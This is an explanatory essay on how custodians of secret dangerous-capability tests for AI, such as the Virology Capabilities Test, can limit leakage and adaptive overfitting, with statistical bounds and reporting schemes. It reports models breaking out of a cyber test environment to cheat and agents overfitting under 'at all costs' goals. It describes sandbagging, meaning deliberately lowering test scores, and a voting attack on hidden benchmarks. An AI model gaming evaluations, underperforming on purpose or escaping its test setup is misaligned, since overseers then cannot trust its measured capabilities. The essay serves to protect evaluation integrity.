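# Rationing access to secret tests of dangerous AI capabilities

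## Secret tests for dangerous capabilities and why each use weakens them

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, usually through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI developers run these tests before releasing a new model, as do government institutes and independent organisations. Some tests are kept secret because a score no longer measures what a model can do if the model was trained on the questions or its developer adjusted it with them in mind. But each use of a test reveals something about it, since the questions go to the model, someone scores the answers, and a result comes back. Whoever holds a secret test therefore has to decide how often to use it, and for whom.

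### What rests on the score

An ordinary benchmark shows whether a model can do a task, but a dangerous-capability test has to connect the task to a way a particular person or group could do harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno frames this as a question of added risk, meaning what the model lets a person do that they could not already do with existing tools. The added risk will be different for a novice than for a well-equipped laboratory.

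The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test, is often the developer's own team. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card (the safety document accompanying a release) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of its evaluations in-house and also engaged outside testers. Governments have their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND test models independently. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) suggested that outside evaluators might deserve more trust, because a worrying result brings a developer extra safety work and so gives it a reason to underreport dangerous abilities.

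Developers use the results to make decisions about release, safeguards and security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past its threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known biological or chemical weapons. It therefore applies real-time filters, access controls and protections against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Google DeepMind also ties security to capability. In April 2026 it raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s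 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Scores alone do not settle these decisions. Anthropic calls its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient, and also has experts try to get dangerous help from the model. But the burden of proof tends to be on showing that a danger is absent. Anthropic's stated reason for putting stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as Ho and Berg recount, was that it could no longer clearly rule the risk out. OpenAI used almost the same wording in 2026 about Critical cyber capability. Because a low score helps a developer rule the danger out, a falsely low score can do a lot of damage.

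### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a convenient example because many developers report results on it. It measures whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment as an experienced colleague would. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

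SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built its virology test. Sixty-eight virologists, who averaged just under six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, and the team removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Expert virologists then answered questions matched to their stated specialties and averaged 22.1%. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the matched questions.

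The human score looks strangely low for a test of people's own specialties. Each answer key is a consensus among several virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. The scoring is also strict, because the multiple-response format requires a model to select every correct option.

Models' scores have kept rising. SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Its next assessment for OpenAI, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, reported about 54% in June. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5.

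These scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic had updated its version of the test to handle the reasoning settings of newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful for risk, which seems right. The reversal suggests that a gap of three or four points means little, even when nothing has leaked.

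Anthropic still treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. The October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already passed that mark. The test can therefore no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in leading models, though it can still show how far one model is ahead of another. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new models, while a harder subset still separates them. If so, leaking the hardest items would do far more damage than leaking the rest.

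A high score also needs careful interpretation because the VCT covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio says explicitly that the test does not measure hazardousness as such. It also does not test whether someone has the materials, equipment or manual skill to carry out the advice.

### Two reasons for secrecy

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons why an evaluator would keep a test set private.

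One reason to keep test items secret is to keep them out of training data. Language models learn from large parts of the internet, so a published question may well end up in a later model's training set. That model can then recall the answer instead of working it out. This is a form of contamination, in which a model reaches the right answer through information about the test rather than the ability being tested. The usual defence is a held-out set, a group of items kept from the developer and out of training data. OpenAI faced this problem when it assessed the cyber abilities of its Astra model in 2026. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company built a further internal test from recently disclosed vulnerabilities, because training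 data can contaminate public benchmarks.

The other reason is that the content may itself be dangerous. SecureBio left a small amount of virology out of the VCT because it judged the material too hazardous. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers more dangerous material, with questions on immune-evasive influenza viruses and coronaviruses and on poxviruses. In another SecureBio task, the model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening tools of companies that synthesise DNA to order. A correct solution would be of some use to an attacker even if no model ever trained on it.

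These reasons call for different kinds of secrecy. Preventing contamination mainly means keeping a test from developers while it is in use. Once the test is retired, a question about a failed cell culture can be published without harm. Hazardous content has to be kept from everyone else indefinitely.

The VCT is somewhere in between. Its makers have described the method publicly, but developers hold the test. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores, quotes Anthropic's statement in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that major labs share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic runs it in-house. This arrangement can keep the questions from the public but not from the companies whose models they are supposed to measure, so protection against contamination depends on those companies' good conduct.

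### What can leak

A test's items, answers and results can each leak without the others, and each gives people a different way to change the score.

The items are the hardest to protect, since the model has to read them. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually sends the questions through an interface that the developer operates, and the developer could log them. Showing an item to any model, person or system from which it could leak is an exposure. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because the developer also has secrets to guard, such as the model's weights, and each side needs something the other wants to withhold. A developer who has the questions but not the answer key can still write practice questions on the same techniques, or hire virologists to answer the originals.

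The answers include the marking scheme as well as the key. SecureBio's World Class Biology test, for example, has free-form answers, which graders check against lists of what an answer must and must not contain. A developer who knew those lists could train a model for what the graders reward. The custodian, the party that holds the secret material and decides who may use it, can protect answers much better than items, because the model never needs to see the answers. SecureBio says in its published principles for model assessment that it withholds solutions and scoring information for private tests from the companies, and it keeps a held-out set that it shares with no outside body.

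Reporting results can also weaken a test, though the harm is less obvious. SecureBio reports only summary figures so that a developer cannot pick out particular tasks and optimise for them. But even a single total shows whether the latest version did better or worse than the one before. If a developer tests ten versions and keeps the one with the score it likes best, that score is partly due to luck on those particular questions. Choosing the next version to test based on earlier results from the same set is called adaptive reuse. The error it causes can grow with the number of results reported, even if no item ever leaks.

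### Two directions of error

Leaked questions can push a score up or down. Suppose a model would score 55% on the VCT without a leak, and 64 questions of average difficulty leak, about a fifth of the test's 322. If the model memorises all 64 answers, its score rises to about 64%. If the developer instead trains it to fail all 64, its score falls to about 44%, which is what o3 scored in April 2025. To bring the score below the experts' 22.1%, the developer would have to train the model to fail about 193 questions, or about 60% of the test.

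A score that is too high leads to unwarranted caution. Restrictions such as Anthropic's on advanced biology also affect legitimate researchers, and a developer who suspects contamination has an excuse to dismiss a high score that is real. But a score that is too low is worse for safety. Ho and Berg observe that a poor result on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good result is ambiguous, so people rely on the low scores. A developer who wants a low score can train the model to refuse the specific test questions or to forget what it needs to answer them, a technique known as unlearning. Either way, the model could keep the same ability on every question outside the test.

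The documented error is scores that are too high. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. They stole answers during the test rather than memorising them in training. There is no published measurement of how much memorisation has raised scores on the VCT. SecureBio looks for leaks by comparing models' results on held-out items with their results on other items, but its statement of principles gives no findings from those checks.

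A developer could deliberately lower a model's score by training it to fail the items of a secret test, though no published case shows this. Ho and Berg argue that developers have a motive to do so. They also have the means, since the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, another benchmark with biology questions, was designed partly to help with unlearning hazardous knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues describe a cruder method that requires no leak, in which the developer submits one version for testing and sells another.

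Ordinary safety training also lowers scores, for innocent reasons, and this effect is well documented. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, although both did better than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the questions they answered. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes wet-lab troubleshooting, the subject of the VCT, as guidance that can be risky in the wrong hands, and OpenAI trains its public models to be cautious with it. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers would underestimate what a model knows.

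The remedy is better elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. SecureBio asks developers for a version without learned refusals, and Anthropic took several of its biology scores from such a version of Mythos 5.1. This works against refusal but would probably not restore knowledge that training has removed.

### Frequent testing and rare testing

Good safety practice involves frequent testing, which uses up test questions quickly. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training because it considers the trend as well as the final version. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within one week in April 2026, and to several of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its public dashboard of biology scores covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and SecureBio adds new models as they appear. Musheno recommends recurring evaluations of systems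 that government agencies buy, with a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. A better prompt, a new tool or a longer reasoning budget can also reveal ability that an earlier test missed, so each is a good reason to retest.

A scored run is one pass of one model version through a test set. SecureBio averages at least ten passes for each VCT score to reduce random variation, which means showing questions at least 3,220 times to one version in one configuration. Repeating a question to the same system does not reveal something new each time, but every new developer, interface and log is another place from which the question can leak, and every reported total is another chance to choose model versions by their scores.

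Replacing the questions is slow. The VCT took 68 specialists to write, and more than a third of their questions failed review. A custodian who wants the scores to stay meaningful has good reason to use the test rarely and report little about the results. But the people deciding whether to release a model want a result for each new version before its release date, in enough detail to act on.

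## How many scored runs a test set can support

The number of results a custodian can safely report depends mainly on how many questions the test has and on whether the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next. A query here means one result reported to someone who can act on it, so ten passes averaged into one score count as one query.

### The error in one score

The VCT's 322 questions are a sample of the thousands that virologists could have written in the same way. A model's true score is the share of all those possible questions that it would answer correctly. Its measured score will be a little higher or lower, depending on which questions happened to be in the test.

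If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n randomly drawn questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 50% and n = 322, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The score will be within about two standard errors of the true share 95% of the time, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true share from about 44.5% to 55.5%.

Averaging ten runs of the test reduces the randomness from the model's answers but does not remove this error, because every run uses the same questions. Only adding questions reduces this error, and halving it takes four times as many, or 1,288 for the VCT.

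### Models chosen in advance

Testing several models creates several chances for a score to be far off. Suppose a developer settles on k models before anyone runs the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts the probability that any one model's score is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives the error bound:

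ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, starts from this bound. With 322 questions and a 5% risk, the bound is 7.6 points for one model, 9.6 for ten, 11.3 for a hundred and 12.8 for a thousand. The figure for one model is higher than the 5.5 points above because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Testing many more models adds little error because k is inside a logarithm. To keep every score within 5 points of its true value, a custodian would need 738 questions for one model and 1,659 for a hundred.

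The bound also applies when a developer tests several finished versions and publishes only the best result. If the versions were equally able and their errors were independent, the best of ten scores would be about 4.3 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 7 points. A developer who wanted a low score could publish the lowest and understate the model's ability by the same amount. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

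Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's votes between pairs of answers, let organisations test variants privately and publish only the best one. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on the Arena's scale.

### When earlier scores guide later versions

The bound holds only if the test questions have no influence on which models the developer submits. Adaptive reuse breaks this condition. Suppose a developer sees that version 3 beat version 2, so it keeps the change that separates them and builds version 4 on it. With a different set of 322 questions, version 3 might have lost, and the developer would have built a different version 4. Version 4 therefore depends on the questions used to score it, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score.

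The calculation becomes valid again if it counts every model that the developer might have submitted. If each report shows only whether a model scored above or below 50%, the developer has one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, for a total of 2^k − 1 over k queries. Putting that total into the formula in place of k brings k out of the logarithm, so the error bound grows roughly as √(k/n). For 322 questions, it is 12.8 points after ten queries and 34 points after a hundred. Reporting exact percentages would allow far more possible models and weaken the bound further.

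The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every adaptive step, but this divides the available data by the number of steps, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Splitting the VCT across ten queries would leave 32 questions for each, with a standard error of almost 9 points.

### The voting attack

A bound of 34 points shows only how large the error could be. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces errors of this kind. It was designed for competitions in which players submit answers to hidden yes/no questions and see their total score. A slightly stronger version works as follows:

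1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random, and note each score.
2. On every sheet that scored below half, reverse all the answers.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the k sheets.
4. Submit the result.

Blum and Hardt throw away the sheets that score below half. Reversing them makes use of every query.

A random sheet gets half the answers right on average, but seldom exactly half. With 322 questions, the typical gap from half is 2.2 percentage points, so after step 2 each sheet is right about 52.2% of the time. Because the sheets all lean slightly towards the correct answers and their errors are random, voting strengthens the lean and cancels much of the randomness.

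To see how much, take one question. Each sheet's chance of being right exceeds its chance of being wrong by about √(2/(πn)). Over k sheets, the correct answer therefore leads by about k·√(2/(πn)) votes on average, and the random variation in that lead has a standard deviation of √k. Dividing the lead by the variation gives √(2k/(πn)), so the majority is right on a share of questions of about

Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

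where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The table compares the result with the error bound for models fixed in advance.

| Queries (k) | Error bound for fixed models, 322 questions | Score of the vote on 322 yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 points | 52% |
| 10 | 9.6 points | 56% |
| 100 | 11.3 points | 67% |
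| 1,000 | 12.8 points | 92% |

The attacker knows nothing about the subject and would still score 50% on new questions. After 100 queries, the error is 17 points, well outside the bound for fixed models, even though only the final submission is adaptive. The attacker could have filled in all the random answer sheets in advance.

Blum and Hardt prove that their version gains an advantage of at least order √(k/n) with probability 2/3. They also tried it on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved rapidly as they made more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance.

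This attack would not work on the VCT as it stands, because random answers would score close to zero under its strict grading. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. The attacker has two models and uses a random rule to decide which one answers each question. After submitting many such rules, the attacker combines the successful ones by majority vote. The choice of model matters only on questions where the two models get different scores.

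Suppose two models each score 55% on the VCT, and each gets 50 questions right that the other gets wrong. By the same formula, a vote over ten random rules would gain about 3 points and a vote over a hundred would gain about 9. The combined system would score 64%, about what either model would score if it had memorised 64 leaked answers, although neither would have learned any new virology.

Allouah and Duchi ran their attack on four public benchmarks with budgets of 2,048 or 32,768 submissions. Even when the attacker saw a score only if it set a new overall record, in a tenth of trials the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions was at least 2.0 to 7.2 points, depending on the benchmark. The gaps were larger when the attacker also saw results for separate tasks.

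A developer who wanted to hide a dangerous capability could use simpler methods, so the attack is useful mainly as a measure of how much a series of total scores alone can reveal.

### What better reporting cannot fix

A custodian could round scores or add random noise instead of reporting them exactly. Theorists have studied the limits of any such method. In their setting, a query is a request for the population average of some yes/no property, such as whether a model gets a question right. The custodian has only n items sampled from the population and must answer every query with a value close to the population average.

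 Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can do this for more than about n³ adaptively chosen queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n². Read the other way round, the earlier result means that k queries need at least about k^(1/3) items, and the later one raises this to the order of √k:

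n ≥ c·√k, for some constant c

Both proofs construct an attacker who works out which items are in the hidden sample. The method comes from efforts to stop film piracy, where a distributor can put a different watermark in each customer's copy so that a pirated version, even one mixed from several copies, can be traced to a customer who took part. In the proofs, the hidden items correspond to the colluding customers, and the custodian's answers correspond to the pirated film. Hardt and Ullman's attacker needs about n² queries to trace each item, and so about n³ for the whole sample. Steinke and Ullman's attacker drops each item from later queries after tracing it, which reduces the total to the order of n². An attacker who knows nearly all the items can then ask about a property on which those items are unrepresentative.

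The results depend on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require items with enough distinct features for the sample size, a condition Steinke and Ullman call mild. The √k scale is close to the best possible, because Dwork and colleagues give an efficient method that adds noise to each answer and needs only slightly more than √k items.

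To hold error at a fixed level over k scored runs, the number of test items must grow with log k if the models are fixed in advance. If the developer adapts its models to earlier scores, the number must in the worst case grow with √k under the best computationally efficient protection, and with k if the custodian reports plain averages.

For a test like the VCT, with a few hundred questions, the growth in error under plain scores matters much more than these lower bounds or the guarantee for noisy answers. For the lower bounds, the square of 322 is about 104,000, far more queries than any developer is likely to make, and the theorem does not fix the constant. The guarantee for noisy answers does not help much because its formula includes a factor of 1/τ^(5/2), where τ is the tolerated error, and that factor is already about 1,800 for an error of 5 points.

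### What happened to heavily used benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and the damage seems to have been small. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran a wide range of existing models on 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

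Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the old scores. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed.

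Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Average accuracy moved by about 14 points when they changed how readily human labellers had to recognise an image for it to be included. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later corrected a bias in how the replication had measured this ease of recognition, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Some of the remainder could still come from reuse of the test set, because the design cannot rule out score inflation that affected all models equally.

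Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which produces scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but five of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap was within 2 percentage points of zero.

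One of the largest contests received 24,532 submissions and had 59,657 public test items. Among the top tenth of entries, the public score was too high by about 1 point. Ordinary competitors inflated their scores far less than the worst case allows. On a yes/no test of the same size, a voting attack with as many queries could have scored about 70% using only random guesses.

One likely reason is that people submit trained models, which tend to resemble one another, rather than random answers. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements also learn little about the test.

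*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a related idea with AI research agents. An agent developed a model using scores from a validation set, and another program condensed the agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or word pieces. A fresh agent given only this prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can hold little information about the quirks of individual test items.

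### Small tests and interested developers

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, about 31 times the size of the VCT. Three of their five exceptions had between 300 and 500 test examples in total. They do not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because small sets give noisy scores and partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries.

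Small test sets did not always lead to measurable overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues' appendix lists a CIFAR-10 contest that scored 1,634 submissions on 300 public images, and it is not among the exceptions where they found overfitting. But their measure averages over all submissions, including early ones that were not influenced by the scores, so it could miss overfitting among the top submissions. With a few hundred items, sampling error can also hide a score inflation of 2 or 3 points.

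Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 30 versions of each model with randomly chosen settings, then compared picking the best version on the test set with picking it on separate validation data. Picking on the test set added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples across its training, validation and test sets. This is a mild form of reuse, since the settings were chosen without using the scores of earlier versions.

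A more aggressive process can overfit a very small set much more severely. In a stress test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), an AI system repeatedly changed its own routing and memory and kept each change that improved its score on 20 fixed examples. The gain on those examples reached 24 points. On 100 separate examples, the gain peaked at 5 points after the first round and became a 2-point loss by the tenth. The system also used the 20 examples to propose its changes, so it had more information than a total score would provide.

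The benchmark studies are also most reassuring about rankings, which matter less for dangerous capabilities. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning every model on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts and left the best model in first place. But a decision about safeguards depends on how a score compares with a threshold, and a shift of 3 points can move a model across it without changing the model's rank.

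Developers also have different motives from Kaggle competitors. The competitors gain nothing by overfitting to the public test, because they know a private one will decide the prize. A developer whose model faces a single secret test, with no fresh one afterwards, lacks that deterrent. It might adjust its safety training after each result until the score falls below a threshold. Even if it made each change in good faith, the final score would tend to understate what the model can do on other questions.

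Bertran and colleagues show how much an agent's goal can matter. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This is a harsher case than one in which agents receive only their scores, because these agents also had access to the data.

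For a test the size of the VCT, 30 queries from a developer acting in good faith would probably shift the score by no more than about 3 points, roughly one standard error. A developer determined to exploit the scores could shift it further. With the two models in the example above, a vote would gain about 5 points after 30 queries and 9 after 100.

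## What a reported score gives away

A custodian can make 30 or 100 queries less risky by reporting less each time. The most revealing report marks every item right or wrong. On a yes/no test, a developer who had the questions could recover the whole answer key from one report by keeping the answers marked right and reversing the rest. Category scores reveal less, but they still show which topics to work on. A single total shows only whether one version of the model did better than another. Rounding the total hides small changes, and a pass/fail result shows only whether the model's score met the threshold.

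### Counting the bits

How much information a report contains depends on how many different results it could have given. A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, which is one bit. The number of correct answers on the VCT's 322 questions has 323 possible values, or about 8.3 bits. A developer's record of past results contains at most the sum of the bits in each report.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this count into a limit on error. If the record has b bits, there are at most 2^b different records the developer could have seen, and so at most 2^b different models it could submit next. Putting 2^b in place of k in the error bound for models chosen in advance gives:

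ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With 322 questions and a 5% risk, the bound is again about 8 points at 0 bits, 13 at 10 bits and 34 at 100 bits. The table applies the formula to different kinds of report.

| Report on 322 questions | Bits per report | Error bound after one report | Error bound after ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 8 points | 13 points |
| Total rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 | 10 points | 23 points |
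| Exact total | 8.3 | 12 points | 31 points |
| Exact scores in five equal categories | 30 | 20 points | 57 points |
| Mark for every question | 322 | 59 points | no limit |

These are worst cases, and the Kaggle results suggest that ordinary developers don't come close to them. But a test that reports only pass or fail is still not safe to use indefinitely, because the voting attack works even if the attacker learns only whether each answer sheet scored above or below 50%.

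The count must also include anything else the developer can observe that depends on the hidden questions. If an evaluator mentions that a model "only just passed", the report contains more than one bit of information.

### Reporting only clear improvements

If most reports repeat what the developer already knew, the record can stay short even after many queries. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, uses this idea. The custodian chooses a step size, such as 5 points, and keeps track of the best score reported so far. For each new version, it does the following:

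1. Score the version on the hidden questions.
2. If the score beats the reported best by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a 5-point step, the reported best score can rise at most about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits. A developer who makes a small change and sees the same score cannot tell whether the change helped or hurt. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions. This bound rises much more slowly with k than the error from plain scores, which can grow with √k.

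In experiments, the Ladder had only a small bias under the voting attack, and its ranking of submissions from a real Kaggle contest had no statistically significant differences from Kaggle's own.

But the guarantee is weak for a test as small as the VCT. With a 10-point step and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's counting method gives a record of about 144 bits, which allows an error of 40 points before adding the step. A tighter count, which uses the fact that the reported best score can only rise, reduces this error to about 23 points.

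The Ladder could help a developer watch for rising capability during training, because it tracks the strongest version so far. But the custodian never reports a lower score, so the Ladder cannot show whether later safety training has reduced a dangerous ability.

### Charging only for disagreement

Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, is for cases where the developer also has a development set of similar questions. The developer can use that set freely, and the custodian uses the held-out set mainly to check that the development score is believable. The custodian chooses a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget of disagreements. For each version, it then takes these steps:

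1. Score the version on both sets.
2. Compare the gap between the scores with the tolerance, after adding some random noise to the tolerance.
3. If the gap is smaller, report the development score, which the developer already knows.
4. If the gap is larger, report the held-out score with some noise added, and take one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

A developer whose development scores are accurate learns almost nothing about the held-out questions and uses almost none of the budget. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out questions, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of the number of held-out questions.

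Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with random labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst chose 500 of 10,000 variables by checking each against both a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples. When the analyst then reused the held-out set to score the finished model, the measured accuracy was over 63%. When the analyst could use the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

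That experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The proof's formula requires about 1.4 million held-out questions to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, while allowing a single disagreement. A custodian with 322 questions could still use the procedure as a sensible rule of thumb, but without the proof's guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the development score is too far above the held-out score, which is the usual worry in machine learning. A custodian testing for dangerous capabilities would want a version that reacts when the held-out score is higher, because a developer could have trained the model to fail the development questions.

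### Asking only whether a model has crossed a line

Many decisions about safeguards depend on whether a model has crossed a danger line, not on its exact score. The above-threshold test reports only whether it has crossed. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes a form of the test in which the custodian adds random noise to the line once, then fresh noise to each version's score. If the noisy score is below the noisy line, the custodian reports "below" and waits for the next version. Otherwise, the custodian reports "above" and stops.

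The custodian can restart the test after an "above" answer. Allowing c such answers among m queries requires a number of questions that grows roughly as √c · log m, so "below" answers add very little to the number required.

The noise makes the report depend only slightly on any single question, a property called differential privacy. A parameter a sets the strength of this privacy, and a smaller a means more noise. Lecture notes by Yu-Xiang Wang give the standard scale of the random noise as 2/a questions for the line and 4/a questions for each score. With a = 1, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 6 questions, or 2 points on the VCT.

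The occasional larger draw matters more for safety. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives a margin that holds for all k answers at once, except with probability β:

(8/a) · ln(2k/β) questions

For ten queries, a 5% risk and a = 1, this is 48 questions, or 15 points on the VCT. If the line is at 50%, the custodian can be confident only that a model reported as "below" scored no more than 65%. A model exactly on the line would be reported as "above" about half the time. The custodian could move the line down to 35%, so that "below" reliably meant 50% or less, but then a model that scored 20% might be reported as "above".

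Even that much noise is too little for the formal guarantee. Keeping the error from reuse within 10 points requires an a of about 0.1, which makes the margin ten times as large, or 480 questions. That is more questions than the whole VCT contains. A custodian would need a test of about 4,800 questions to bring the margin down to 10 points.

With only a few hundred questions, the custodian does better to leave out the noise and rely on stopping. Suppose the custodian reports exact "above" and "below" answers and stops after the first "above". Until then, the developer has seen only "below", so its plan allows only one possible series of versions, fixed before the first run. The error bound for 100 versions is therefore 11.3 points, the same as for models chosen in advance, compared with 34 points for 100 unrestricted pass/fail reports. If the custodian stops after the second "above" instead,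 the bound is about 14 points. SparseValidate, another method from Dwork and colleagues, uses the same kind of count of possible series.

A developer trying to get under the line will usually produce the opposite pattern, a run of "above" answers and then a "below". The custodian should then stop at the first "below", and the same bound applies. That "below" could still be luck, so one that comes after many failures is weaker evidence than one on the first attempt.

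The line also has to be near the level that current models reach. If it were set at the virologists' average of 22.1%, every leading model would be reported as "above".

### Why category scores cost more

A developer or regulator may reasonably want to know whether a model is better at growing viruses or at designing DNA. Allouah and Duchi show that reporting several such scores can undo the protection that comes from reporting only improvements.

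If a test reports only a total score, the developer learns something new from a version only when it sets a record, which cannot happen often if each record must beat the last by a clear margin. If the test reports scores for several categories, people can weight them differently, and each weighting has its own best model. A version with a poor total can still be the best for someone who cares mostly about one category. Far more versions can therefore set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals something about the hidden questions.

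Allouah and Duchi calculate how many questions a test needs to keep the best score accurate for every weighting. If the number of categories is fixed, the number of questions grows with log k for k submissions, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of categories reaches some constant times log k, the number of questions grows with √k, the same rate as for answering arbitrary adaptive queries. For 1,000 submissions, log k is about 7, so the faster growth could begin with fairly few categories, though the theorem does not specify the constant. The √k rate applies even if the custodian names only the best model and gives no scores.

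They compared two kinds of report using attacks that put random combinations of two models to a vote. One kind gave a version's total score only when it set a new record. The other gave a version's category scores unless an earlier version had done at least as well in every category and better in at least one. In a tenth of trials, the gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions was at least as large as the table shows. A "false winner" is a final system produced by the vote that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

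| Benchmark | Reused questions | Submissions | Gap, totals | Gap, categories | False winners, totals | False winners, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 32,768 | 3.86 points | 6.36 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 2,048 | 7.22 points | 10.54 points | 76% | 88% |
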